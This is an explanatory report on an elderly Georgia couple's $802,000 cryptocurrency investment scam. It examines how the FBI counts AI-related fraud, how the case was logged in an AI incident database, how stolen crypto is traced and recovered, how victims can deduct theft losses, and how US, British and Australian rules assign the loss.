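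The definition is broad. If someone lost money on an investment advertised as an "AI trading bot", the complaint would contain a reference to AI even if the bot didn't exist and the scammers used no AI. The FBI also counts the whole loss in each complaint. If a victim loses $500,000 and mentions that the scammer's profile photo looked AI-generated, the full $500,000 is added to the total, however little the photo contributed to the loss.

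The FBI sometimes uses stronger wording than its definition supports. Its report refers to investment complaints with a "reported AI-nexus", but to romance scams with a "likely" one and to business email scams "involving AI". iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* went further and wrongly described the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud". The figure is the total loss in investment complaints that mention AI.

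### Errors in both directions

Victims can easily miss the use of AI. An earlier FBI warning, IC3's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), lists uses that leave little for a victim to notice, such as translating messages, writing them faster and producing content for fake cryptocurrency investment sites. All the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT at work. If they were typical, many victims have unknowingly received messages that an LLM helped to write.

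For this reason, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be correct if every complaint that mentioned AI really involved it, but victims can also assume AI was involved when it wasn't. *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, from AARP, the American organization for older people, describes David, who lent money to a woman he had met online and later suspected she was an AI creation. He may be right, but a complaint that mentioned his suspicion would meet the FBI's definition either way.

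The FBI makes a weaker argument for an undercount. Its report compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment fraud losses and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". The comparison doesn't show this, because the gap would also exist if most investment scams had not used AI.

The FBI could get the same count whether AI plays a part in many investment scams or few. Suppose AI plays a part in half of them, 10% of those victims mention it, and 2% of the other victims mention it by mistake. Then 6% of complaints would mention AI, which is the share the FBI found. The share would also be 6% if AI played a part in only 5% of the scams, 25% of those victims mentioned it, and 5% of the others mentioned it by mistake. To estimate the true share, the FBI would need to investigate a random sample of complaints, including ones that don't mention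 AI.

The FBI's figure of $893 million is probably much too low if any use of AI counts, including translation, given what the scam workers reported. It could be too low or too high as an estimate of the losses AI caused, because many scammers who used AI could have stolen the same money without it.

The count also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI has no comparable figure for earlier years. In Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, former Secret Service official Mike Centrella says a recent rise in fraud losses is "almost certainly" due to AI. The FBI's data only partly support this. Losses reported to IC3 grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and losses in AI-related complaints would account for only a fifth of that increase even if there had been none the year before. Unnoticed use of AI could explain some of the rest, but so could better-organized scams or more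 people reporting them.

The Dunaways' complaint may be part of the FBI's count. Their family reported the scam to IC3, and if they repeated what police had reportedly told them about an AI-generated site, the complaint would meet the definition of AI-related. The same unsupported remark would then be the basis for both the incident in the database and about $802,000 of the FBI's $893 million. Someone who cited both records could mistakenly think they confirmed each other.

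### How the Dunaways' loss compares

People aged 60 and over filed 13,685 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and reported losing $2.76 billion, an average of about $202,000 each. The Dunaways reported losing $802,000, roughly four times that average. Even if that figure included invented profits and they had deposited only $535,000, they would have lost more than two and a half times the average.

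The average loss rises steeply with age, from about $25,000 for people in their twenties to $86,000 for those in their forties and $140,000 for those in their fifties. Older people have usually had longer to save, and retirees may be able to withdraw their savings. A few very large losses can raise an average, so the typical victim over 60 probably lost less than $202,000. The Dunaways' loss was therefore unusually large, but not extraordinary. Across all types of crime, 12,444 people aged 60 and over reported losing more than $100,000.

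The size of the loss is not evidence that AI was involved, because how much a victim loses depends heavily on how much they have and can borrow. In the Washington complaint about WEB3, an investor reported losing $488,100, and the state regulator does not mention AI in its account.

### Whether to log weakly evidenced cases

The best argument for logging a case like this is that better evidence may never emerge. Police rarely make arrests in internet scams, so a database limited to cases with convictions would omit nearly all of them and mostly contain those whose perpetrators were easiest to catch. It would rarely include criminals in foreign scam compounds, even if they used AI more than anyone else.

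Early reports can also reveal a new method before anyone has proved a case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists spotting new risks as one use of incident reports, along with preventing repeated harms, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers. Ten weak reports of AI-generated account pages, from police departments that had not spoken to each other, would be a good reason to investigate, but the pattern would be visible only if someone had recorded each report, starting with the first.

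An entry can also preserve doubts that other accounts leave out, as Hoodline's retelling did. Atherton and McGregor's guide discourages using derivative rewrites as sources, and Hoodline's article is not among the three reports. Under the guide, editors should also revise, reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines an AI claim.

This safeguard is weaker for local scams, which may never receive any later reporting. In the Dunaways' case, nothing appears to have been published that would prompt a correction. An unsupported claim could stay in the database indefinitely because nobody looked into it again.

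The qualifiers also help only people who read the entry, because they don't appear in counts of incidents by tag or in charts showing AI scams rising year by year. Someone looking for new kinds of fraud can check the entries and discard false leads, but each doubtful case changes an insurer's estimate of how often AI causes a loss. Atherton and McGregor warn against using the database to estimate such rates. They call it a selective archive, not a census, and note that it probably overrepresents wealthy countries and English-language news.

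The database has no good alternative to listing the Dunaways' case as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that in 2022 the editors had a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the definition of an incident. They created a looser category, the "issue", for harms that have yet to happen or that nobody has detected. That category doesn't fit the Dunaways' loss, which is known to have happened. Only the involvement of AI is uncertain, so an editor must either log the case as an incident or leave it out.

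Logging Incident 1681 is better than leaving it out, because the entry describes its sources accurately and others may want to check the claim that AI was involved. But the database should also have a searchable field for how strong the evidence of AI is. The field could separate court findings and technical examinations from claims that reporters attribute to unnamed officials. Researchers could then exclude Incident 1681 from counts of proven cases and still find it when they look for possible ones.

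## When stolen cryptocurrency is recovered

Georgia authorities announced three cases between August and November 2026 in which fraud victims got stolen cryptocurrency back. Such recoveries are uncommon and often partial, because investigators have to find the coins while a company can still freeze them. The Dunaways' chances of recovery therefore depend on where their money went, and whether the scammers used AI makes little difference.

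### Three Georgia recoveries

An elderly couple in Oconee County saw a computer pop-up claiming that someone had breached their bank account. They contacted the scammer, who pretended to be from the FTC and told them to withdraw cash and put it into a cryptocurrency kiosk, an ATM-like machine that converts cash into coins. The scammer stayed on the phone and coached them on how to avoid suspicion at the bank. According to the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Seizure and Return of Cryptocurrency to Elderly Fraud Victims* (2026), the coins moved quickly through several wallets to an exchange, where investigators seized them. A court then ordered the coins returned to the couple.

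The Cobb County case, announced eight days later, is much more like the Dunaways'. A stranger on social media claimed to share acquaintances with the victim and eventually introduced a fake trading platform, which displayed invented returns and allowed a modest withdrawal. After the victim had deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars, the platform showed a total loss, and the stranger said the same. This may have been a way to avoid a police report, since someone who thinks they made a bad trade has no reason to file one. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI) traced "a significant portion" of the money to an exchange, and the Georgia Attorney General's Office helped seize it and get a court order.

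The office didn't publish how much the victims lost or got back in either August case, or how soon they went to the police. It also didn't mention AI, even though the Cobb County platform used the same false gains and small payout that had convinced Jerry Dunaway.

In November, a Columbia County woman got about $151,000 back. A scammer had contacted her on LinkedIn and sent her a link to a fake version of an app called Onchain. WSB-TV's *Georgia woman gets $151K back after falling for fake cryptocurrency investment app* (2026) reports that the scammer moved the coins as she deposited them. The GBI traced and seized the money with help from the county sheriff, and the attorney general's office verified the trace and handled the return. The state's announcement, reprinted in Valdosta Today's *GBI Traces $151,000 in Crypto Stolen in Columbia County Scam* (2026), calls this sum "a portion of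 the stolen crypto", so she must have lost more.

### From the blockchain to a court order

An investigator starts with the victim's payment records, especially the address that received the coins and the code that identifies each transfer. The investigator then follows the coins along the blockchain until the coins reach an address that a company controls, even if the scammers have split them or mixed them with other victims' money.

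That company is often an exchange, because scammers eventually want ordinary money. The exchange controls the keys, so it can stop a customer from withdrawing the coins.

The issuer of a stablecoin may also be able to help. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Issuers of the largest stablecoins, such as Tether, can freeze their coins at a particular address, even in a scammer's own wallet. Nobody can do this with bitcoin, which has no issuer. In both of the August cases, the money had reached an exchange.

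A freeze only stops the coins from moving. Investigators then have to show a court that the coins came from the crime and who owns them, which is harder when a wallet holds several people's money. In the AARP podcast episode *The Crypto Detectives*, Wisconsin police detective Scott Simons describes following one victim's $550,000 to a wallet that also held other funds. He traced those funds back to other victims, at least three dozen by his estimate, and police seized all $800,000.

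Authorities can return money without arresting anyone. Federal prosecutors can use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property that doesn't require a conviction. In southern Georgia they used it to take and sell stolen cryptocurrency and return about $84,000 to the owner, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Georgia's *U.S. Attorney Heap Announces Forfeiture of Cryptocurrency and Return of Fraud Proceeds*. Bryan County News' *Local victim of cryptocurrency scam gets good news* reports that the owner had lost more than $124,000, which means about two-thirds was returned. In that case, though, the thief made unauthorized transfers from the victim's wallet, whereas Jerry was tricked into investing.

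Some states are also changing their laws to make returns easier. In October 2026, California gave prosecutors a new tool for returning stolen digital assets, according to *Attorney General Bonta's Sponsored Bill to Return Stolen Digital Assets to Victims* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Where the trail ends

Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is often easier than recovering it. In AARP's *Double Scam*, a Colorado novelist named Josh describes losing more than $100,000 to a woman he met on a dating app. A police officer experienced with these scams traced the money "pretty much right away", but then had to seek warrants. The officer eventually told Josh that the money had gone to China, and Josh says the effort more or less ended there.

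The recipients are often outside the United States and don't have to comply with American police, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Flagler County stolen cryptocurrency case cracked, funds returned to victims* explains. Coins can also sit in a private wallet, where investigators can see them but can't move them without the private key. If the scammers have already exchanged the coins for cash and withdrawn it, there is nothing left to freeze. The addresses linked to tickmilleas.com, for example, were empty when FBI agents found them.

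### How much victims get back

Florida has published more complete figures than Georgia. In May 2026 its attorney general announced four returns to scam victims, described in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Returns $229,000 to Victims of Cryptocurrency Scams*.

| Florida victim | Reported to police | Lost | Returned | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 69, Sarasota County | October 2025 | Over $970,000 | $139,400 | 14% |
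| Woman, 77, St. Johns County | July 2025 | $165,000 | $17,376 | 11% |
| Woman who used a dating app, St. Johns County | December 2024 | Over $108,000 | $45,156 | 42% |
| Man, 77, Marion County | November 2024 | Over $160,000 | $27,162 | 17% |

Together, the four victims recovered about 16% of their losses, seven to 18 months after they went to the police. Three of them had paid into fake investment platforms. The Sarasota man's app showed gains of more than $3.2 million, and he contacted the police when it required him to pay another $325,000 before he could withdraw.

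Even 16% is probably much more than the typical victim recovers, because attorneys general announce their successes and these figures leave out victims who got nothing back.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Historic Crypto Fraud Recovery*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office in April 2026, reported that investigators had recovered all of the stolen funds, worth $5.4 million, in a romance scam that turned into an investment scam. One man had lost more than $450,000 and was so sure it was gone that he never filed a police report, according to News4JAX's *Florida man thought $450K he lost in crypto scam was gone* (2026). He learned otherwise when sheriff's investigators knocked on his door.

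### The Dunaways' chances

Jerry called 911 in early June 2025, about three months after Van Buren's first message. The chance of recovering his coins could depend heavily on when the scammers got them. If he had been sending them coins all along, they had up to three months to move the first payments but much less time to move the last. If they emptied his own wallet at the end, he may have called within days of the theft.

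The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that officers told Jerry some people had recovered their losses years later, but investigators told FOX 5 Atlanta that this is rare. Both statements are consistent with the Georgia and Florida cases. By December 2026 the Dunaways had waited about 18 months, as long as the slowest of the four Florida cases took, so the delay alone doesn't rule out a recovery. But if they recovered the same 16% share, they would get back about $131,000 and still have lost more than $670,000.

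A recovery wouldn't necessarily reveal whether AI generated the "ghost site", because investigators can trace coins without examining the website. But an exchange's records might identify an account holder, and that person's devices might show how the scammers built the site or wrote their messages.

### The FBI's process for freezing transfers

The FBI has a faster process for money still in the banking system. When someone reports a fraudulent transfer to IC3, its Recovery Asset Team can ask a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can try to freeze it there. In *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the FBI tells victims to contact their own bank as soon as they recognize the fraud, ask it to recall or reverse the transfer, and file a detailed IC3 complaint.

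In 2025 the team used this process in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. The FBI calls this percentage its "success rate", but it covers only the incidents in which the team started the process. The frozen money was about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year. After a bank freezes money, it still has to return it.

The process is rarely used for older victims of investment fraud. Of the incidents, 642 involved people aged 60 and over, and the team froze about half of the $65 million they had lost. Only 64 of those incidents were investment or cryptocurrency investment fraud. People in that age group filed 16,926 investment fraud complaints, or roughly 264 for each of those 64 incidents.

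The reason is probably the order of the payments. In one 2025 case, home buyers wired $449,000 to a scammer posing as their attorneys, and the full amount was still in the recipient's account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. In a relationship investment scam, the bank transfer often goes to the victim's own account at an exchange, and that account may be empty by the time anyone reports the fraud.

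### Warning people who are still paying

The FBI's Operation Level Up warns people before they send more money, which avoids having to recover it. In 2025, agents notified 3,780 people.

The FBI estimates that the 2025 warnings saved victims about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. This figure is harder to verify than the amount in a frozen account, because nobody knows how much each person would have paid without a warning. But some individual cases are fairly clear. Agents stopped one person from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings, another from selling her house to invest $500,000, and a third from borrowing $400,000 to send to the scammers.

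A warning can help even late in a scam, because victims' payments tend to grow. None of the accounts of the Dunaways' case mentions the FBI contacting Jerry before he called 911.

Agents also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention in 2025. Learning about the fraud can itself be dangerous, so how agents break the news matters.

### Recovery scams

IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, including 2,529 from people aged 60 and over. Complainants reported $1.4 billion in losses, but the FBI cautions that this may include money lost in the original fraud, so the recovery scammers may have taken much less.

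Josh lost money a second time through one of these offers. While searching online for help, he found a company that asked for no fee in advance, only a share of whatever it recovered. This reassured him, since he had no money left. The company soon said it had his coins, but that he would have to put $35,000 into a new wallet before he could get them. He borrowed the money from his retired parents and lost it.

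The company then called the disappearance an error and asked for a "gas fee", a charge for processing a cryptocurrency transfer. Josh's brother told him it was a scam but lent him about $3,000, and later lent him more. The fake platform had used the same method, demanding a deposit for a "security audit" before it would release his supposed winnings.

Real recoveries can be hard to tell from fake ones. The Florida man who hadn't filed a report had good reason to suspect the strangers who said they had found his money, but they were real investigators. The FBI reports more complaints about scammers who impersonate government officials and recovery firms. A victim can check by calling the agency on a number they looked up themselves, and should refuse any request to send money or cryptocurrency to release recovered funds.

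The Dunaways may be easy targets for people who offer to recover stolen money for a fee, because their names and the size of their loss are public. None of the news accounts mentions anyone making them such an offer.

### Taxes on stolen money

Victims can also owe tax on money they no longer have, because a withdrawal from a tax-deferred retirement account, such as a traditional 401(k), generally counts as income even if the owner sends it straight to a scammer. An adviser quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS gives new guidance for scam victims to deduct theft losses* said of such victims, "you look like a million-dollar earner on paper but have no money."

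People under 59½ generally owe an additional 10% tax on early withdrawals from retirement accounts, with no exception for scams. The Dunaways are too old for that tax to apply. Their sons mentioned savings and stocks but didn't say whether any of the money came from a retirement account.

A deduction for the theft can reduce the bill. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Chief Counsel Advice on Theft Loss Deductions for Scam Victims* (2025), from an independent office within the IRS, explains a legal memo that the tax agency released in March 2025. Scam victims can deduct a loss if it meets three conditions:

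- The crime counts as theft under state law.
- The victim has no reasonable prospect of getting the money back.
- The victim entered into the transaction to make a profit.

The third condition became more important in July 2025, when Congress made permanent a limit on deducting personal theft losses. Since 2018, people had been able to deduct these losses only if a federally declared disaster caused them, and that limit was due to expire at the end of 2025. The IRS's *Casualty loss deduction expanded and made permanent* confirms that state-declared disasters also count from 2026, which doesn't help scam victims. But the disaster rule applies to personal losses, not losses on investments made for profit, so victims of fake trading platforms can still use the March 2025 memo.

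Relationship investment scams mix friendship or romance with investment, so whether a payment is deductible depends on its purpose. Greenback Tax Services' *Investment Scam Losses Stay Deductible as Tax Court Allows $925,000 Claim* summarizes the memo as generally allowing a deduction for a payment to a trading platform that turns out not to exist, but not for money sent to help someone online with a personal emergency. Jerry was trying to make money, so he probably meets this condition.

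The victim also seems likely to meet the condition about state law, since Gwinnett police listed theft by deception among the offenses. But the police called the charges placeholders, and *Pig Butchering Victims Must Prove Theft Under State Criminal Law*, from the law firm Carlton Fields, stresses that the victim has to prove the theft.

It is less clear whether Jerry meets the condition about recovery. Police told him there was "always a chance" of getting the money back, but a remote chance isn't necessarily a reasonable prospect. If he did have a reasonable prospect of recovering some of the money, the couple would have to wait to deduct that part of the loss. Such questions can end up in court. In *Deutsch v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court considered in August 2026 what counts as theft, when the victim discovered it and whether recovery was likely, according to Current Federal Tax Developments'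 *Unmasking the $70 Million Dubai Fraud*. Ezel's *Scam-loss deduction depends on the victim’s profit motive* notes that taxpayers may not cite the IRS memo as precedent, so the memo can't settle such a dispute.

Victims can generally deduct only their tax basis, according to Financial Planning's *IRS rules to deduct fraud losses on taxes give victims some leeway*. For someone who bought cryptocurrency and sent it to a scammer, this is roughly what they paid for the coins. Fictitious profits shown on a fake platform don't count. The couple's accountant would therefore need to know whether the $802,000 was money they had paid in or a balance displayed on the site.

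A deduction also returns only part of the loss, because it reduces taxable income. A person who pays 22% tax on that income would save $22,000 from a $100,000 deduction.

The timing can make the deduction worth even less. The Taxpayer Advocate Service gives the example of someone who earns $50,000 a year and withdraws $100,000 from a 401(k) for a scammer, which raises their taxable income that year to $150,000. If they discover the fraud two years later, they must deduct the loss from that year's $50,000 income, which may be too small to use the whole deduction. The Service has asked Congress to let victims amend the earlier return instead. The Dunaways made their payments and discovered the fraud in the same year, so they would avoid this mismatch if they could claim the loss for 2025.

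## Who could have stopped the payments, and who bears the loss

A bank, broker or exchange probably had the best chance of stopping the Dunaways' payments, but US law rarely requires these companies to refund a payment that a customer authorized. The couple bear the loss unless someone recovers the coins. British rules probably wouldn't have entitled them to a refund either if Jerry bought cryptocurrency in his own name before sending it to the scammers.

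Nobody has published the route the couple's money took. The press accounts name WhatsApp and "CryptoWallet", but no bank, broker, lender or exchange, so the companies the couple used may differ from those on the usual route. It is also unclear how many transfers Jerry made, whether any company questioned him about them, and what he answered. Nothing shows that any of the companies was at fault.

### The messaging service

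An encrypted messaging service such as WhatsApp can't normally read users' messages, but it can see when an account is contacting many strangers and act on reports from users. It can also close accounts, as Meta did after the FBI told it about the compound behind tickmilleas.com.

US law puts little pressure on it to do so. The Associated Press (AP) and FRONTLINE, an American documentary series, investigated how the US treats scam victims and found that the law broadly protects social media companies from liability for the content they carry, even scams. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Scams in the US are at a record high* (2026) gives the findings in full.

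Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) want Congress to consider the SCAM Act, which would penalize technology platforms over fraudulent advertisements but wouldn't cover a private message like the one Jerry received. They also suggest that two federal regulators consider requiring companies to remove scam messages and the accounts behind them, which would be more relevant to his case.

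### Banks, brokers and exchanges

Banks and brokers can see how closely a victim's payments resemble those of other victims, which the victim may not see. They can ask questions, delay a transfer or refuse it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, analyzed 33,904 reports of suspected cryptocurrency investment scams that financial companies had filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025. The reports covered about $12.7 billion in financial activity. FinCEN linked this sum only to suspected scams, although news reports described it as stolen.

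Each company usually saw just one phase of the scam, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. Banks noticed customers sending money to cryptocurrency companies, while investment firms noticed customers selling their holdings. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* gives the example of a $50,000 transfer, which by itself looks like a customer moving their own money but looks much riskier alongside emptied savings, a liquidated retirement account and several new loans.

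If the Dunaways used three different companies for their savings, stocks and loans, none of the companies may have seen the whole pattern. One victim in FinCEN's analysis was twice refused a personal loan after explaining that he wanted to invest in a venture his online partner had recommended. He still raised money from his retirement account, a personal loan and credit lines on his home.

The law requires financial companies to report suspicious activity to the government, but a report doesn't stop the payment. FinCEN encourages companies to share their suspicions with each other and offers them legal protection if they do, but sharing is voluntary.

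Whether a bank has to refund a customer depends mainly on who authorized the payment. The almost 50-year-old Electronic Funds Transfer Act protects customers when someone takes their money without permission. If a scammer tricks the customer into approving the transfer, the protection is "at best thin", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026).

Of the 58 victims AP and FRONTLINE interviewed, only Alice Lin got any money back. Lin, now 83, had about $720,000 in savings when an online friend persuaded her to put her money into cryptocurrency platforms. She sued JPMorgan Chase under a California law on financial elder abuse, arguing that it should have flagged her unusually large transfers. The bank said its staff had questioned her and given her written warnings. It settled for an undisclosed amount and called the settlement a business decision.

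A California law probably wouldn't help a couple in Georgia. Laws that protect only older people would also miss most victims, since people over 60 accounted for about a quarter of the reports FinCEN analyzed.

Unlike a bank, an exchange can see the address that will receive the coins. It can compare that address with a list of known scam addresses and hold the payment if it finds a match. But a new address may not be on any list, and a customer who has made several such payments without complaint may look like a satisfied investor.

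Exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies reported about $5.5 billion of the suspicious activity in FinCEN's analysis, while banks reported $6.4 billion. But the GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law that regulates stablecoins, doesn't require companies to return stolen funds to fraud victims.

Some states have been tougher on cryptocurrency kiosks. According to AARP, Arizona lets victims apply for refunds, Maine won a $1.9 million settlement from a kiosk operator, and Indiana has banned the machines. None of the accounts of the Dunaways' case mentions a kiosk.

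### Wallets, websites and AI tools

If the customer holds the keys to a wallet, the company that wrote the software can't cancel a payment. At most, it can warn the customer about a suspicious address or website. Such a warning may have been the last chance to stop Jerry's payments, but it is unclear whether CryptoWallet was that kind of wallet or part of the fraud.

A website host can take a scam site offline so that new victims don't see it. The authorities can also seize the site's domain, but the law makes this harder. Karen Seifert, who directs the Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, told Congress in March 2026 that prosecutors can't seize a website merely because criminals used it for fraud. They also have to show money laundering, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Strike Force Counts What It Freezes* (2026). Relationship investment scams usually involve laundering, but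 proving it takes work that a host doesn't have to do before closing an account.

An AI provider can see what customers ask its models to do, and can refuse requests or ban accounts. No general federal law appears to require it to check whether a customer's website is a scam. It is also the company least likely to know about the payments. Even if an AI tool built Jerry's "ghost site", its provider may have seen only a request for a trading page, months before he sent any money.

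### What victims met when they asked for help

One of the victims in the AP and FRONTLINE investigation, a widower named Simon, lost almost exactly what the Dunaways reported losing, $800,000, to a woman he met online. He had borrowed $185,000 of it, which he still had to repay, along with tens of thousands of dollars in tax. Police told him to "kiss that money goodbye". Reporters later showed him hundreds of pages of his conversations and used leaked documents and wallet addresses to trace his money to a compound in Myanmar, but he still hasn't got it back.

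Others described being treated as suspects. Debra Fox, who lost $58,000 in a romance scam, said a bank representative told her she would be responsible for anything fraudulent linked to her accounts. Chris Scott, who lost $400,000, said she went to her local FBI office four times and could only file an online complaint, which nobody acknowledged.

Donna Gregory, a retired FBI unit chief who worked on IC3 for 23 years, said the bureau can investigate only about 10% to 12% of the cases people report there. The House committee says that every US attorney's office sets its own minimum loss for opening an investigation, so where a victim lives may affect whether anyone looks into the case.

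Brian Glick, who lost $575,000, got further than most victims. He collected thousands of screenshots and persuaded an FBI agent to ask Tether to freeze the coins. Tether refused, saying the money had moved within hours and that the addresses now held other users' funds. Glick was furious, but freezing those addresses without a legal order could have taken money from people who had nothing to do with the scam.

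AP and FRONTLINE chose whom to interview, so one recovery in 58 isn't an estimate of how often American victims get their money back. The interviews are better evidence of how many obstacles a victim can face, even one who reports the crime and keeps good records.

### The executive order and Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on March 6, 2026. The order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to write a plan for dismantling the groups behind scam centers. It also gave the attorney general 90 days to recommend a Victims Restoration Program, which would pay victims from money the government seizes from these groups. The order itself gives victims no right they can enforce in court.

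The 90 days ended on June 4. As of December 4, Bureaucracy Times had found no public recommendation. The Strike Force said in October that it had restrained just over $1 billion in cryptocurrency. Earlier, a Justice Department spokesperson could not tell AP and FRONTLINE what, if anything, had gone back to victims.

Progress on enforcement has been more visible. In November the Justice Department (2026) reported action in over 400 cases against more than 800 defendants since the order. That total includes verdicts and sentences, so some cases probably began before the order. The FBI also said it had directly warned over 11,000 Americans.

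The most relevant development for a couple like the Dunaways may be the Threat Disruption Center, which the Justice and Homeland Security departments announced the same month. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims' cash* (Markovic, 2026) describes it as linking police with private companies so that they can pause victims' payments. The center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and added over 6,600 wallet addresses to a screening network, according to *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026). Adding those addresses could help exchanges recognize a scammer's wallet before a customer's coins leave, but it came more than a year too late for Jerry.

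Congress was considering more than a dozen bills on scams by September. The House committee's Republicans support several:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| STOP Payments Fraud Act | Let banks delay access to incoming wires and some checks when they suspect fraud |
| GUARD Act | Let state and local police spend certain federal grants on fraud investigations |
| Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act | Let regulators set up a pilot program giving community banks access to new fraud-prevention tools |
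| AI PLAN Act | Require a federal report on the risks of AI in financial crime |

None of the four would require banks or exchanges to reimburse scam victims. A separate proposal, the Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act, would restore a tax deduction for victims, reducing their losses at the government's expense rather than the companies'.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have generally had to reimburse customers whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer. The rule covers transfers through Faster Payments, the system that carries most such transfers between UK accounts. The bank that sent the money and the one that received it share the cost.

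The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 6* (2024), a presentation for the industry, lists the questions a bank should ask about each payment in a claim:

- Did the victim authorize it?
- Did it go to someone, or serve a purpose, that the victim hadn't intended?
- Did it go to a "relevant account", meaning one in the UK that can send or receive Faster Payments?
- Was that account outside the victim's control?

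The last question usually rules out someone who bought cryptocurrency in their own name, because their bank transfer went to their own exchange account. FINTRAIL's *Details of new UK requirements* reports that the regulator gave this situation as an example of a loss the policy doesn't cover.

Who bears the loss can depend on small differences in the payment route. The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 7* (2024) distinguishes an exchange account that the customer controls from one in the customer's name that the scammer controls. If the scammer manipulated the customer into opening the account, the outcome "depends on control".

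| Where the victim's bank transfer went | Would the British rule pay? |
|---|---|
| A scammer's account at a UK bank | Generally yes |
| A UK account whose owner passes stolen money on to scammers | Generally yes |
| The victim's own exchange account, which the victim controls | No |
| An exchange account in the victim's name, which the scammer controls | Possibly, if it is a relevant account |

If Jerry had been a British customer and had taken the usual route through his own exchange account, he would therefore have received nothing under this rule. If he had instead sent a bank transfer directly to the scammers' UK account, he could have claimed up to £85,000 (around $110,000), or about a seventh of the couple's reported loss.

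The regulator originally set the limit at £415,000. The lower limit still covers 99.8% of these scams by number, according to Better Regulation, but the loss of someone's life savings could easily fall in the other 0.2%.

### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's framework depends more on what the companies did. Banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms must act to prevent and respond to scams. If they don't do enough, they can face fines or have to compensate victims, according to AP and FRONTLINE, but a fine alone wouldn't give a victim any money.

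Having bought the cryptocurrency in their own name would therefore be less of an obstacle for an Australian victim, because their claim would depend mainly on whether a company had failed in its duties. The victim might argue that their bank ignored several large and unusual transfers. But the bank could answer that it had asked sensible questions and given clear warnings, and the victim might get nothing. A claim against the exchange is less certain to be possible, because cryptocurrency exchanges aren't among the three groups that AP and FRONTLINE list.

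Britain's rule makes payment companies pay even if the victim met the scammer through a social network. Australia's framework can also hold the digital platform responsible for its own failures, which would matter for a victim like Jerry only if the platform had missed something it should have caught.

Singapore addresses the problem of own-name purchases more directly. A law passed in 2025 lets police temporarily restrict the bank transfers of someone they believe is being scammed, even if that person objects. Police can therefore step in while the victim is still moving money to their own exchange account.

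### Should the companies pay?

The best argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent losses victims can't foresee. A retiree may face one of these scams in a lifetime, but a large bank sees thousands and can learn to recognize them. Having to refund customers also gives the bank a financial reason to look for scams.

Banks may also be unknowingly helping to move the stolen money. ProPublica reports that Chinese-language Telegram channels offer to rent US bank accounts to scammers. Prosecutors alleged that Bank of America let 176 customers open accounts using the same small home as their address. No victim could have spotted that, which is a good reason for Britain to charge part of the refund to the receiving bank.

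Critics of the British rule worry that refunds will make people careless. Foot Anstey's *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement* reports concerns that the rule asks too little caution of customers and doesn't require them to be honest with their bank, which matters because scammers often coach victims on what to say. Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Victim failed to answer scam questionnaire truthfully* (2026) describes a New Zealand case in which a man who lost NZ$65,000 had given his bank misleading answers. The bank offered him $6,250 toward the loss, plus $3,000 for its slow investigation.

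The worry that refunds make people careless seems weak for relationship investment scams. Most victims the FBI contacted didn't know they were being scammed, so they had no reason to think about a refund. An £85,000 refund limit also leaves someone who invests $800,000 with most of the risk.

False claims are a more serious problem, especially with cryptocurrency. A customer could buy coins, send them to another wallet they own and tell the bank that a scammer had taken them. The blockchain wouldn't show who owned the second wallet. Any country that extended refunds to purchases made in the customer's own name would need a way to check claims, perhaps by requiring a police report and evidence linking the receiving wallet to a known scam.

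Prevention also burdens honest customers. AP and FRONTLINE found that Britain's rule had led to slower transfers, more staff and sometimes a conversation about why the customer wanted to send the money. A delay of a few days and a phone call would be a nuisance for a $50 payment, but they seem a small burden for a 74-year-old's first transfer of several hundred thousand dollars to an exchange.

Automatic refunds are harder to justify than delays, because a bank that asks good questions may still fail to persuade a customer who trusts the scammer more. Australia's approach handles this better than Britain's, since a company that has done enough may not have to pay. But it gives victims less certainty, and they may have to argue about what a bank should have noticed.

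### Do the rules depend on AI?

None of these rules depends on whether scammers used AI. The British rules concern the payment and the accounts, the Australian framework concerns what companies did, and US banking law concerns whether the customer authorized the payment. Proof that AI generated the "ghost site" would therefore not strengthen the Dunaways' claim against a bank.

Jerry probably authorized the payments, since by his account he chose to invest more. If the malware that WSB-TV reported had instead moved money out of the couple's bank account without his approval, they might have had the stronger protection that US law gives for unauthorized transfers.

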